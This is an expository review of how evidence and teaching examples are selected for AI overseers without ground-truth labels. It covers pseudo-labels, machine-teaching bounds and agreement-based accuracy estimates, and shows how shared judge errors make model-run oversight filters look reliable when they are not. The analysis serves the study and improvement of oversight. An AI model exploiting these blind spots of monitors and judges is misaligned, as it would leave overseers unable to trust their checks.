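# Selecting evidence and examples for AI oversight without ground-truth labels

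## What is selected, for whom, and why labels are missing

In AI oversight, an *overseer* judges whether an AI system's answer, proof or decision is acceptable. The overseer is a person or a model acting for one. Overseers rarely see everything, so some procedure, now often another model, selects which quotations, worked examples or cases to show them. It usually has to do this without *ground-truth labels*, which are records of the correct answer or verdict that are reliable enough to score other judgements against (many papers call them gold or golden labels). The selection then depends on a model's opinion, and if that opinion is wrong, the overseer may never find out.

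A rater might have to decide whether an AI is right that strawberries contain vitamin C, in an amount that is a significant part of what a person needs in a day. The rater sees three quotations from the web, picked by another model. An article on berries gives 5 to 50 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fresh strawberries, a health page lists the daily need for adults as 40 mg, and a US Department of Agriculture database gives 58.8 mg per 100 g. By the database figure, 100 g of strawberries provides almost one and a half times the daily need, but at the bottom of the article's range it provides only an eighth. A rater who saw only the health page and the database would accept the claim at once, but might well hesitate if the article replaced the database.

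The example comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which reports trials run at Google DeepMind with raters recruited online. The software guarantees that each quotation is verbatim but not that these are the right three, and a notice warns raters that the evidence may be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". For each sentence, the model searched the web and picked quotations up to 50 separate times. Raters saw only the run that a scoring model scored highest among those whose verdict matched the majority. The AI's verdict therefore influenced which quotations raters saw, even in the versions of the trial that hid the verdict from them.

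### Evidence, exemplars and cases

The *selector* is the procedure or model that decides what the overseer sees. *Evidence* is material that bears on one particular output, so bad evidence harms only the verdict on that output. Examples include the strawberry quotations, a search result, and the outcome of a software test.

An *exemplar* is a worked case meant to teach an overseer something that applies to other cases. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) notes that raters, whether people or models, are often given a rubric, guidelines and a few already rated examples. A small group of exemplars chosen to teach is a *teaching set*. Its answers can normally be trusted because they are gold labels, and *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) lists training new annotators as one of the standard uses of such labels.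 Without gold labels, the answers reflect whatever the selector believed, and a wrong exemplar can distort every later verdict.

The selector may also decide whether a person looks at a case at all. Jain and colleagues did this by confidence, which they measured as the share of the model's runs that agreed with the majority verdict; sentences with low agreement went to people. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, work on AI-written solutions to hard mathematical problems, where a model rejects some candidates and experts read the rest. The model can throw away a valid solution, which nobody will then see, or pass an invalid one, which wastes an expert's time. Write p for the share of candidates that are valid, FNR for the share of valid ones that the model rejects, and TNR for the share of invalid ones that it rejects. For every valid solution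 that reaches them, the experts must read on average

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

candidates. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is valid. With no filter the experts read 100 for each valid one. A filter that rejects nine invalid candidates in ten and loses one valid solution in twenty brings this down to about 11. The two errors do not weigh the same, since a discarded discovery may be gone for good, so the method caps the false rejections and only then tries to reject as much of the rest as it can.

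### Why the labels are missing

Papers tend to list the reasons for missing labels together. He et al. mention the price of labels, the difficulty of recruiting experts, privacy rules and the lack of an agreed standard. It is useful to separate these reasons because a bigger budget removes some of the obstacles but not others.

Labels are sometimes missing because checking an answer takes too much work. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. A lawyer could check any of these answers, but only by going back to the records, which is the work the model was supposed to save. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the same imbalance in research, where an analysis takes moments to generate but checking it can mean reading the original sources,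 reproducing a result or asking another expert, even when the analysis turns out to be sound. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that each new reader who wants to verify the work has to repeat the effort. This is the least serious of the reasons, because a modest budget is enough to get some *anchor labels*, a small number of trusted labels that settle what the unlabelled data leave open.

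In other cases, no available expert can judge the whole answer at any price. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can tell that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular but cannot identify it. Each specialist can rule out an option in their own field, but no one available can confirm the right one.

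Raters may also disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on the reader's culture, and whether a long answer is helpful depends on how much the reader wanted to know. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this from rater error. A careful rater may consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable and pick one only because the form allows only one answer, whereas an inattentive rater picks an answer they would change on a second look. A majority vote produces a label in both cases, but when two answers are reasonable, the label is partly a product of the form, which makes it less reliable for validating a selector.

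Finally, the outcome may not have happened yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built part of their benchmark from questions that resolve only in 2028. Expertise does not help here, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) accordingly treats slow feedback and scarce expertise as separate drivers of the cost of verification. Other outcomes never happen because an earlier decision prevented them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how detention before trial hides what the defendant would have done on release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Selectors that route cases to people create it too, because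 human verdicts exist only for the cases the selector sent, and mistakes among the others go unrecorded.

### From the pool to the verdict

*ProofVerifier* (2026) aims to train a model that checks mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Having experts annotate every proof was too expensive.

1. Someone collects an unlabelled pool, here pairs of problems and AI-written proofs. If a certain kind of mistake is absent from the pool, no later step can put it back.
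2. A *model-based teacher*, a model whose judgements stand in for ground truth, labels the pool. In this case three models give five judgements on each proof, three of them from DeepSeek-R1. Labels of this sort are *pseudo-labels*: a model produced them, and the later steps use them as if they were correct. The teacher may be wrong, and several teachers may be wrong together. A *shared error* is a mistake that two or more judges make on the same item, so that their agreement hides it.
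3. The selector keeps only the proofs on which all five judgements agree. This throws out doubtful labels, along with correct ones on proofs that happened to split the models. It does not touch shared errors, which look exactly like well-founded agreement.
4. The overseer receives what is left. People audit the proofs in slices, each slice holding one combination of problem source, prompting method and proof-writing model, and a slice that fails goes out whole. The auditors cannot notice what the selector has already removed. They may also lean towards a label that they have seen before making up their own minds, which is why *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that human raters should not see the output of the tool they are helping to test.
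5. Somebody gives a verdict. In an experiment, whoever gives the final one is the *judge*, whether a person or a model. A judge can slip unaided. A judge with an AI adviser can also fall into *over-reliance*, which means following the advice where it is wrong and doing worse than without it.
6. The verdict goes into training or evaluation. In training, a mistake that recurs in the labels can become a habit of the student model. (Where the student is more capable than its teacher, researchers speak of *weak-to-strong training*.) In evaluation the mistake becomes part of the yardstick, and a system that answers correctly loses a mark for it.

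The last of these happens in careful work too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper about how far to trust evaluation signals, humans scored 15 of the 54 code directories in one benchmark, and a model calibrated on human scores scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that it argues against this arrangement, and says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

One party can hold more than one role. In the strawberry case, a single model searched, picked the quotations and formed its own verdict, so it was both teacher and selector. It was also a version of Google's Gemini checking sentences from the Gemini chatbot, so an error common to both could have passed from the sentence into the evidence for it, leaving only the rater to catch it. The term "LLM-as-a-judge" can also mislead, because it means any large language model that rates outputs, and such a model may be the teacher,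 the selector or the judge.

### Selecting without labels and evaluating without labels

A method can run without labels while its inventors still need labels to find out whether it works. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a pool by itself. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels with a high score

U = αP − I

where P adds up the log-probability that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others, I counts logical contradictions (two different answers to one question both marked true, say), and α sets the balance between them. No correct answer enters the search. The researchers then train the model on these pseudo-labels and measure its accuracy against the benchmarks' golden labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account of such methods, calls the optimisation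 unsupervised and the training pipeline around it semi-supervised.

Most published experiments on selection use tasks that have labels, withhold those labels from the selector, and then use them to score the results. This design is sensible, but it limits the experiments to tasks that somebody could label. Applying the results to tasks that nobody can label assumes that the method behaves the same way there, which the experiments don't test.

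Choosing a threshold can also reintroduce labels. Nie and colleagues withhold the reference solutions from their verifier, but they need to know which solutions are valid to find the threshold that keeps false rejections under a cap. They suggest that a small sample could be enough in practice. Jain and colleagues sent a sentence to people when the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower. They chose that cut-off from the range where accuracy against the golden labels was highest, and they list the lack of a separate calibration set as a limitation.

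When the answers really are unknown, researchers look for substitutes. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange websites and used models to screen out false solutions before people reviewed the rest. Because these questions had no known answers, the researchers scored the screening models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Those scores are useful to the extent that the two sets of questions resemble each other.

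Even known answers need checking. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes how experts rechecked the questions and answers of that same exam to repair faulty items. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) estimates that more than a quarter of the original test labels in a benchmark of medical calculations were probably wrong. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the golden labels for school mathematics relied on another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare each solution's intermediate steps with the reference. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer reviews, machines labelled most of the claims, and people labelled 300 by hand so that readers can see how far to trust the machine labels.

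Evaluation without any labels is possible in a limited form. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a candidate wins an election and a 70% chance that someone else does, anyone can point out the mistake before the vote. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) stresses the convenience of being able to check consistency immediately, since accuracy can't be checked until after the event. But forecasts of 90% and 10% would be consistent and may still be badly wrong. To learn whether consistency is related to accuracy, Paleka and colleagues had to use questions whose outcomes were already known.

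### What each kind of study can establish

Yin and colleagues show how to estimate a system's accuracy A on questions with K options when specialists only rule options out. A right answer is never the ruled-out option, and a wrong answer avoids that option with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). The system therefore avoids the ruled-out option in a share q = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1) of cases, which gives A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is right 70% of the time. The derivation assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out, which the protocol ensures by sending each question to a randomly chosen specialist. It also assumes that specialists never rule out the right answer, which the algebra cannot guarantee, so this has to be checked.

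Simulations that use a model as the judge are cheap enough for researchers to vary one element of the chain at a time over thousands of cases, but a model may be swayed by different things than a person. Trials with people measure the effect on actual overseers, but only on those recruited, with the screen and instructions they had. Practice or higher stakes may change the results. Training experiments show whether a student model does better or worse on a test after learning from selected pseudo-labels, but the final score does not show which labels caused harm unless the experimenters also follow individual errors from teacher to student.

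Validation studies test whether an available signal, such as agreement or confidence, tracks correctness on examples already labeled for correctness, so any flaws in those labels carry over into the results. Case reports can show that a method found something real. For instance, Nie and colleagues ran their verifier on 11 OpenAI preprints to look for mistakes. Experts can check each reported mistake, but no one has a list of the mistakes the search missed.

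## Theory: teaching from a teacher that is partly wrong

*Machine teaching* is the mathematical theory of choosing examples to teach with. A teacher that already knows a rule looks for the smallest set of labelled examples that will bring a learner's error below some tolerance. The teacher is usually an algorithm, and the learner can be a person or a model. The rule might separate moths from butterflies, valid proofs from invalid ones, or cases where an AI's advice deserves trust from cases where it doesn't.

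Without ground-truth labels, nobody can be this kind of teacher. A model-based teacher has only its own judgement of what the rule is. But some theorists have studied teachers with gaps in their knowledge, and their results help show which gaps matter.

### Choosing the smallest teaching set

In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) wanted to train workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to sort pictures of animals. They had true labels for only a small pool of pictures, and hoped that workers who learned to sort these would also sort new pictures correctly.

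One task used synthetic pictures of two invented insect species, Weevil, with a small head, and Vespula, with a big head in a contrasting colour. A worker might go by head size or by colour, or have either cue backwards. The researchers assume that a worker keeps a rule for as long as the examples fit it. When an example contradicts the rule, the worker jumps at random to another one, with a preference for rules that have done well so far. Write h for a rule and P₀(h) for the probability that the worker starts with it. After a set of examples A, the rule's score is

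Q(h|A) = P₀(h) × the product, over every example x in A that h gets wrong, of 1 / (1 + exp(α|h(x)|))

where |h(x)| is how confidently the rule labels x, and α is how strongly the worker reacts to mistakes. Each mistake at least halves a rule's score, and a confident mistake cuts it further. The probability that the worker ends up with a rule is that rule's share of the total score. If α is infinite, the worker drops a rule for good at its first mistake, which is what older theory assumed.

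Let h\* be the target rule, which the teacher knows, and err(h) the share of pictures that h labels differently from h\*. The teacher wants the smallest set A that brings the worker's expected error down to a tolerance ε. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest subsets that together cover a collection. Here each example "covers" the wrong rules that it contradicts. Singla and colleagues therefore replace the worker's error with an objective that is easier to optimise:

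F(A) = Σ (P₀(h) − Q(h|A)) × err(h)

F adds up the score that each rule has lost, weighted by how wrong the rule is. An example adds less to F later in a lesson, because the rules it contradicts have already lost most of their score. These diminishing returns guarantee that a greedy method does reasonably well. The researchers' method, STRICT, starts with no examples, repeatedly adds the one that raises F the most, and stops once F reaches Σ P₀(h)err(h) − P₀(h\*)ε. At that point, the error-weighted score left in the wrong rules is at most ε times the score of the target rule, so the worker's expected error is at most ε. This works because correctly labelled examples never contradict the target rule, so its score never falls.

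The greedy set can still be much larger than the smallest possible one. With 16 rules, all equally likely at the start, and a tolerance of 5%, the theorem allows STRICT about 5.8 times as many examples as the smallest set that meets a stricter tolerance of 0.16%.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on 1,600 workers: 780 sorted the insects, 300 sorted photographs of butterflies and moths, and 520 picked out an endangered woodpecker. In all three tasks, workers taught by STRICT did better on new pictures than untaught workers (p = 0.01 for butterflies and below 0.001 for the other two). It is less clear that the choice of examples mattered. STRICT's advantage over randomly chosen examples had a p-value of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers, and the paper does not report this test for the butterflies. These tests compared group averages rather than individual workers' scores,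 so they had few data points. STRICT's advantage over the older method was clearer on the woodpeckers (p = 0.002). The older method assumes a perfect learner and starts with hard pictures, whereas STRICT starts with easy ones.

### Gaps in the teacher's knowledge

STRICT requires the initial probability of each rule, a model of how the learner reacts to mistakes, the true labels, and the features of a picture that the learner looks at. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) make each of these inaccurate in turn and ask whether the teaching still works. They use a slightly simpler learner, in which each mistake multiplies a rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the *learning rate*, between 0 and 1.

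**The learner's starting beliefs.** Suppose that the teacher's estimate of each P₀(h) is at most a fraction δ₁ too low or δ₂ too high. The learner's error after the lesson is then at most

ε(1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

With a tolerance of 0.05 and estimates that are up to 20% off in either direction, this comes to 0.05 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 0.075. The lesson is also at most as long as the best one for a tolerance of 0.05 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.033. The errors in the estimates have a small effect because examples only multiply the scores, so an estimate that starts 20% too high is still 20% too high after a hundred examples.

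**The learning rate.** If the teacher has the learning rate wrong, the error compounds, because the learner applies the rate again with every example. The proof uses a learner with two rules, one always right and the other always wrong. Suppose the learner halves a rule's score each time the rule is wrong, but the teacher thinks the learner cuts it by 60%. The learner starts out favouring the wrong rule by about 18,600 to 1. The teacher calculates that 14 examples will multiply these odds by 0.4¹⁴, bringing them down to 0.05 to 1, so it stops there. The examples actually multiply the odds by 0.5¹⁴, which leaves them at 1.14 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule, and the learner gets 53% of cases wrong.

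If the teacher underestimates the learning rate, the lesson is longer than necessary. But the theorem covers the worst case, and the failure depends on a very stubborn learner. If the same learner starts with even odds, the teacher stops after four examples and the error is 5.9%, a little above the tolerance.

Devidze and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from stopping at the wrong time rather than from choosing the wrong examples. This may be why Singla and colleagues saw little harm in their simulations, where a teacher that assumed any α from 1 to 5 did about as well as one that knew the true value. Devidze and colleagues suggest testing the learner during the lesson and stopping when it has made enough progress, but marking the tests requires trusted labels.

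**Labels for only part of the pool.** Suppose now that experts have labelled a random sample of the pictures, and the teacher adopts the rule that fits the sample best. Let δ₂ now stand for the largest gap, over all rules, between a rule's error on the sample and its error on the whole pool. The theorem bounds the learner's error by

(ε × Qmax + δ₂) / P₀(h\*)

where Qmax is the highest starting probability of any rule. This can be very loose. With 67 equally likely rules it comes to ε + 67δ₂, so a gap of just one percentage point raises the bound by 67 points. A small change to the proof, which the paper doesn't make, removes the factor of 67. The gap δ₂ enters the proof multiplied by the learner's total score, and dividing by that total straight away gives a bound of ε + δ₂. (This uses the fact that the adopted rule fits every labelled example, so its score never falls.) With ε = 0.001 and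 a gap of 0.01, the learner's error is then at most 0.011, where the published bound gives 0.671.

Keeping the lesson short is harder. In one of the paper's illustrations, two pictures at the edge of the data are enough to teach the rule, but if the sample lacks them, the teacher needs six others. To exclude such cases, the theorem requires that any useful set of pictures has a near copy in the sample. It also requires smoothness, meaning that a slight shift in the pictures' features changes only a few of the labels any rule gives them.

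**Noisy features.** The teacher may also measure the pictures differently from how the learner sees them, and so miscalculate which rules an example contradicts. Smoothness limits the number of miscalculations, but each one can multiply the error bound by 1 / (1 − η), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.5, three miscalculations make the bound eight times as high. The theorem also assumes that at least one rule makes no errors under the teacher's measurements.

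Devidze and colleagues ran simulations on the butterflies and moths, using 160 labelled pictures, 67 equally likely rules, a learning rate of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.001, and averaged the results over 10 runs. Teaching remained effective when the teacher's estimates of the learner's starting beliefs were off by as much as 80%, when half of the labels were missing, or when the features had random noise added. As the theorem predicts, overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the lesson very long.

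For missing labels, these results go beyond what the theorem guarantees, although the paper presents them as confirming its theorems. The theorem's bound on lesson length is informative only if δ₂ is below 0.001/67, about 0.000015, and with 160 pictures almost any sample will have a larger gap. The evidence that lessons stay short therefore comes from a simulation on one well-behaved set of pictures. The simulated learners also followed the assumed model exactly, which real people may not do.

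### A learner that misapplies the rules

The theory so far assumes that the learner can always tell whether an example fits a rule. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops this assumption, because both people and language models make mistakes when checking examples against a rule. For instance, someone testing the rule "prime numbers" may believe that 27 is prime.

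In their simplest example, there are two rules and two items. The first item fits only the wrong rule, and the second fits only the target. The learner misjudges the first item 10% of the time and the second 20% of the time, whichever rule it is checking. If the teacher shows only the second item, as a positive example, the learner settles on the target with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Showing only the first item, as a negative example, raises the probability to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Showing both raises it to 0.89, provided that the learner counts how often each rule fits instead of discarding a rule after one failure. For a learner that counts this way, extra examples never reduce the chance of success, as long as its error rates are the same for every rule and below one half.

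The researchers tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small language model. For each number up to 1,000, they asked it 20 times whether 5 divides the number, and did the same for 7, 11, 13 and 17, which gave an error rate for every check. Then they showed it a number that only one of the five divides and asked it 100 times which one. On numbers it could check reliably, the model picked the wrong divisor less than 10% of the time. A teacher that ignored these error rates could choose a number on which the model failed more than half the time, and sometimes every time. The task is closer to arithmetic than to learning a concept, and the relationship between error rates and wrong answers was weaker when the model needed two examples to find the answer. Still, the experiment suggests that a selector should test which examples its learner can follow.

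The teacher in this theory knows the target and labels every example correctly. If it mislabeled the first item in the two-rule example, the learner would choose the wrong rule with probability 0.81, and a learner that never made checking errors would always choose it. A wrong label therefore misleads careful learners more often than careless ones.

### When the labels themselves are wrong

Devidze and colleagues study teachers that may lack labels or misjudge a picture's features but never give a wrong label. A model-based teacher can give wrong labels, and it may do so systematically, for example by calling every moth of a certain kind a butterfly.

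Random mistakes are manageable. Zhou, Nelakurthi and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd Teaching with Imperfect Labels*, train their teacher on labels of which some are wrong. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and that the chances for the two classes add up to less than 1. If both classes have the same error rate ρ, the training cost C of a prediction becomes

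((1 − ρ) × C(label shown) − ρ × C(other label)) / (1 − 2ρ)

On average, this loss equals the loss the true label would have given, because the subtracted part cancels the contribution of the wrong labels. So with enough data, the teacher can learn the right rule from a partly wrong pool. To test this, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels on two sets of animal pictures and 25% on a set of documents, then had the trained teacher give lessons to 61 graduate students. Students who also saw which parts of an item had led the teacher to its label improved more than students who saw no explanations. The researchers then used the students' confident answers to correct the pool, and a model retrained on the corrected labels did better on the cat pictures and the documents. It hardly improved on the pictures of dogs and their relatives, because most of the wrong labels that strongly influenced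 the model remained.

The correction fails when the mistakes follow a pattern. Singla and colleagues used equal numbers of pictures of four species, including the tiger moth, which is easy to mistake for a butterfly. A teacher that labels every tiger moth a butterfly and gets everything else right would be wrong on a quarter of the pictures. Its error rates would be 50% for moths and zero for butterflies, which is within the limit that Zhou and colleagues set. But putting these rates into the general version of the formula leaves the loss for any picture labelled "butterfly" unchanged, so a model trained on the corrected loss still learns that tiger moths are butterflies. The formula assumes the mistakes are spread evenly over all the moths and can't detect that they aren't.

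None of these papers bounds the harm from such a teacher, but a simple bound takes only a few lines to derive. If the learner agrees with the teacher about a case, and the teacher is right about it, then the learner is right as well. The learner can be wrong only where it disagrees with the teacher or where the teacher is wrong. Therefore

learner's true error ≤ learner's disagreement with the teacher + teacher's error rate

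Better selection of examples reduces only the learner's disagreement with the teacher. If the learner disagrees with the tiger-moth teacher on 5% of pictures after a lesson, the learner's true error is between 20% and 30%. If better selection reduces the disagreement to zero, the error is exactly 25%. STRICT would not detect this error, because it would measure every rule against the teacher's mistaken one. It would stop when the learner came within the tolerance of that rule and count the lesson as a success.

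The bound looks like the ε + δ₂ for a partly labelled pool, but while the sampling gap δ₂ shrinks as experts label more pictures, the teacher's error rate stays the same however many pseudo-labels it adds. Estimating that error rate also requires at least some anchor labels, because the pseudo-labels alone are not enough.

Cleaning the pool could make things worse. Singla and colleagues removed the few pictures whose true labels disagreed with their target rule, which did little harm because the rule was nearly right. If a model-based teacher's pool contained some correctly labelled tiger moths, the same step would remove them, the only evidence that the rule was wrong.

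For tasks with two possible labels, the bound becomes an equation. The learner's error equals its disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's error rate, minus twice the share of cases where the teacher is wrong and the learner disagrees. A learner therefore makes fewer errors than its teacher, as some students do in weak-to-strong training, only if more than half of its disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes. A selector that rewards all agreement with the teacher also removes the disagreements that correct the teacher's mistakes.

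### Teaching without a teacher

If no trustworthy teacher exists, the learners themselves may know enough between them. Yang and Baba (2020), in *Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers*, take this route. They build on the work of Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, where the teacher picks one example at a time and watches how the student changes. The student's rule is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the target is another list w\*. After each example the student moves to w − ηg, where g is the direction in which the student's loss on that example grows fastest. The teacher picks the example that minimises

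η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨w − w\*, g⟩

The size of g measures how hard the example is for the student, and the product on the right measures how far the correction points towards the target. The teacher therefore favors examples that are easy but useful. It needs w\*, w and the true labels.

Yang and Baba replace all three with estimates:

1. The students take an exam on unlabelled cases.
2. An algorithm uses their answers to estimate every student's weights and the target together. It looks for weights that explain the answers well while keeping the students' weights close to the target.
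3. The estimated target labels the pool, which produces pseudo-labels.
4. Each student receives the example that should move their estimated weights closest to the estimated target, and the cycle begins again.

Once the students' weights are fixed, the best estimate of the target in step 2 is the average of those weights, shrunk slightly towards zero. The shrinkage doesn't change which side of the decision boundary a case falls on, so the pseudo-labels are the answers that the averaged weights would give.

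This works only if several assumptions hold. The students' weights must scatter around the truth, so that their errors cancel in the average. Some of the students must already be good at the task. The students and the algorithm must use the same features, and the students must learn as the update rule describes.

Yang and Baba tested the method only on simulated students, in groups of ten. One task used the synthetic insects, and the other was to judge from 11 measurements whether a red wine was of good quality. The method helped weak students most, provided their group included some able ones. In groups without able students, it did no better than choosing examples at random. Giving an exam every 100 rounds worked almost as well as giving one every round.

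On the wine task, the best students in the most able groups got worse. Yang and Baba attribute this to wrong pseudo-labels. Able students suffer most from these because the update rule makes each correction proportional to the probability that the student gives to the label *not* shown. A student who is 95% sure of the right answer barely moves when the label confirms it, but moves 19 times as far when the label is wrong. A weak student at 50% moves equally far either way, so a wrong label does less harm and a right one helps more.

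The simulation also created the students by adding random noise to the true weights, which guaranteed that the most important assumption held. Real students may have read the same misleading guide, and language models may have learned from the same text. If they all overweight one feature by the same amount, their average does too, and the pseudo-labels repeat the mistake. More students or longer exams would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong target.

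## Theory: what agreement between judges can and cannot reveal

One way to estimate a teacher's error rate without labels is to ask several judges and measure how often they agree. Under strong assumptions, three judges' answers are enough to calculate how accurate each judge is. But we can't tell from the answers alone whether those assumptions hold, and there are good reasons to doubt them for language models.

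### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The best-known method comes from medicine. Doctors may record different things about the same patient, and often nobody knows the true answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates anyway. Their model, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write out in full, gives every item a hidden true class and every rater a table of error rates. Raters can have very different tables. But among items of the same true class, one rater's mistake must not make another's more likely. The probability of all the recorded ratings is then

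Π (over items) Σ (over classes k) π(k) × Π (over raters j) θⱼ(k, the rating j gave)

where π(k) is how common class k is, and θⱼ(k, r) is the probability that rater j gives the rating r to an item of class k. The method looks for the values of π and θ that make the recorded ratings most probable:

1. Guess the true class of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth and count each rater's errors.
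3. Use the error rates to work out new probabilities for each item's class, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The weights in step 3 can be very unequal. With two classes, a rater who is right 95% of the time outweighs seven who are right 60% of the time. Pullin and colleagues point out that the procedure also tends to produce error-rate estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Their software avoids this by starting with a weak prior assumption, equivalent to about eight imaginary ratings, that raters are right 60% of the time.

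For yes/no questions and three judges, no iteration is necessary. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve the problem with one formula. Suppose that half of the items are really "yes", that each judge is as accurate on these as on the others, and that the judges err independently. Let p₁ be the accuracy of judge 1 and rescale it to a₁ = 2p₁ − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

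agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (1 + a₁a₂) / 2

If c₁₂ stands for 2 × agreement − 1, this means that c₁₂ = a₁a₂. The other two pairs give c₁₃ = a₁a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only judge 1:

a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

Everything on the right side of the formula can be computed without labels. If three judges are each 80% accurate, any two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items, so each c is 0.36. The formula then gives a₁² = 0.36, so a₁ = 0.6 and p₁ = 80%. The method also works when the judges differ in accuracy. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Two judges would not be enough, because 68% agreement could come from two judges at 80% or from one at 86% and one at 75%.

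Taking the positive square root means assuming that the judges are better than chance. The value of a₁ could also be −0.6, because three judges who are each wrong 80% of the time agree exactly as often as three who are each right 80% of the time. The assumption is usually safe for a whole set of items, but less safe for items picked because models find them hard.

Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. Fu and colleagues developed the formula for labelling sources that can fail for different reasons. For example, an analyst looking for interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news might combine a face-recognition network with a script that searches the captions for his name. Bad lighting can cause the network to miss his face, but it doesn't affect the caption search. Language models that judge the same text have much more in common, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)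 lists shared training data, model families and post-training among the reasons to expect their errors to coincide.

### When the judges are wrong together

In an invented example, three judges are all wrong on the same quarter of the items, perhaps because something in those items misleads all three. On the rest they err independently, and each is right 93.3% of the time. Each judge's true accuracy is therefore 0.75 × 93.3% = 70%.

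Any two judges agree on all of the quarter of items that are traps and on 87.6% of the rest, so they agree on 90.7% overall. This gives c = 0.813 and a = √c = 0.902, which the formula converts to an accuracy of about 95%.

Nobody could notice the error by looking harder at the votes. Suppose that the special quarter consisted of very easy items, which all three judges always get right, and nothing else changed. The votes would look the same:

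| | All wrong on the quarter | All right on the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two judges | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Items on which all three agree | 86% | 86% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 95% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 70% | 95% |

Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. With thirty of them, an analyst might well notice that they all agree on some items, but still wouldn't know whether those items were easy or had misled every judge.

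Shared errors also undermine selectors that keep only unanimous items, as *ProofVerifier* does before its human audit. If the quarter is a trap, a majority vote over the whole pool gets 26% of the labels wrong. Among the unanimous items, 29% are wrong, because the filter mainly removes items on which two judges were right and one was wrong. The formula predicts about one wrong label in 7,000. This gap is easy to detect if any trusted labels are available, because checking 20 of the unanimous items at random would reveal about six mistakes.

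Real judges often make mistakes on the same items. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models contradicted the human reference on 38 items of one language-inference test. If their errors were independent, we would expect far fewer than one such item. Some of this clustering may occur because certain items are hard, but it can still lead the Dawid–Skene method to wrong labels. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid–Skene labelled 70.7% of the items on a similar test correctly, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote, though it beat the majority by 0.8 points on one of the three other tests.

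### What the votes leave open

In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of the point about easy items and traps. Suppose the truth about an item influences the judges' answers only through information they all share. For example, they might all judge a proof from the same summary. If 30% of the proofs with a certain summary are invalid, no rule for combining the judges' answers can have an error rate below 30% on those proofs, however many judges there are.

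The second half of the theorem limits what an observer can learn from the judges' answers. The distribution of the answers depends on how common each Z is and how judges respond to it, but not on how often items with that Z are correct. If the panel's verdict is a function of Z alone, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100% without changing any statistic of the votes. The Dawid–Skene method recovers a hidden class that explains why the judges agree, but an observer cannot tell from the votes whether that class is "correct". If judges react to fluent prose, the class may be "fluent", and the error rates then describe how well each judge detects fluency.

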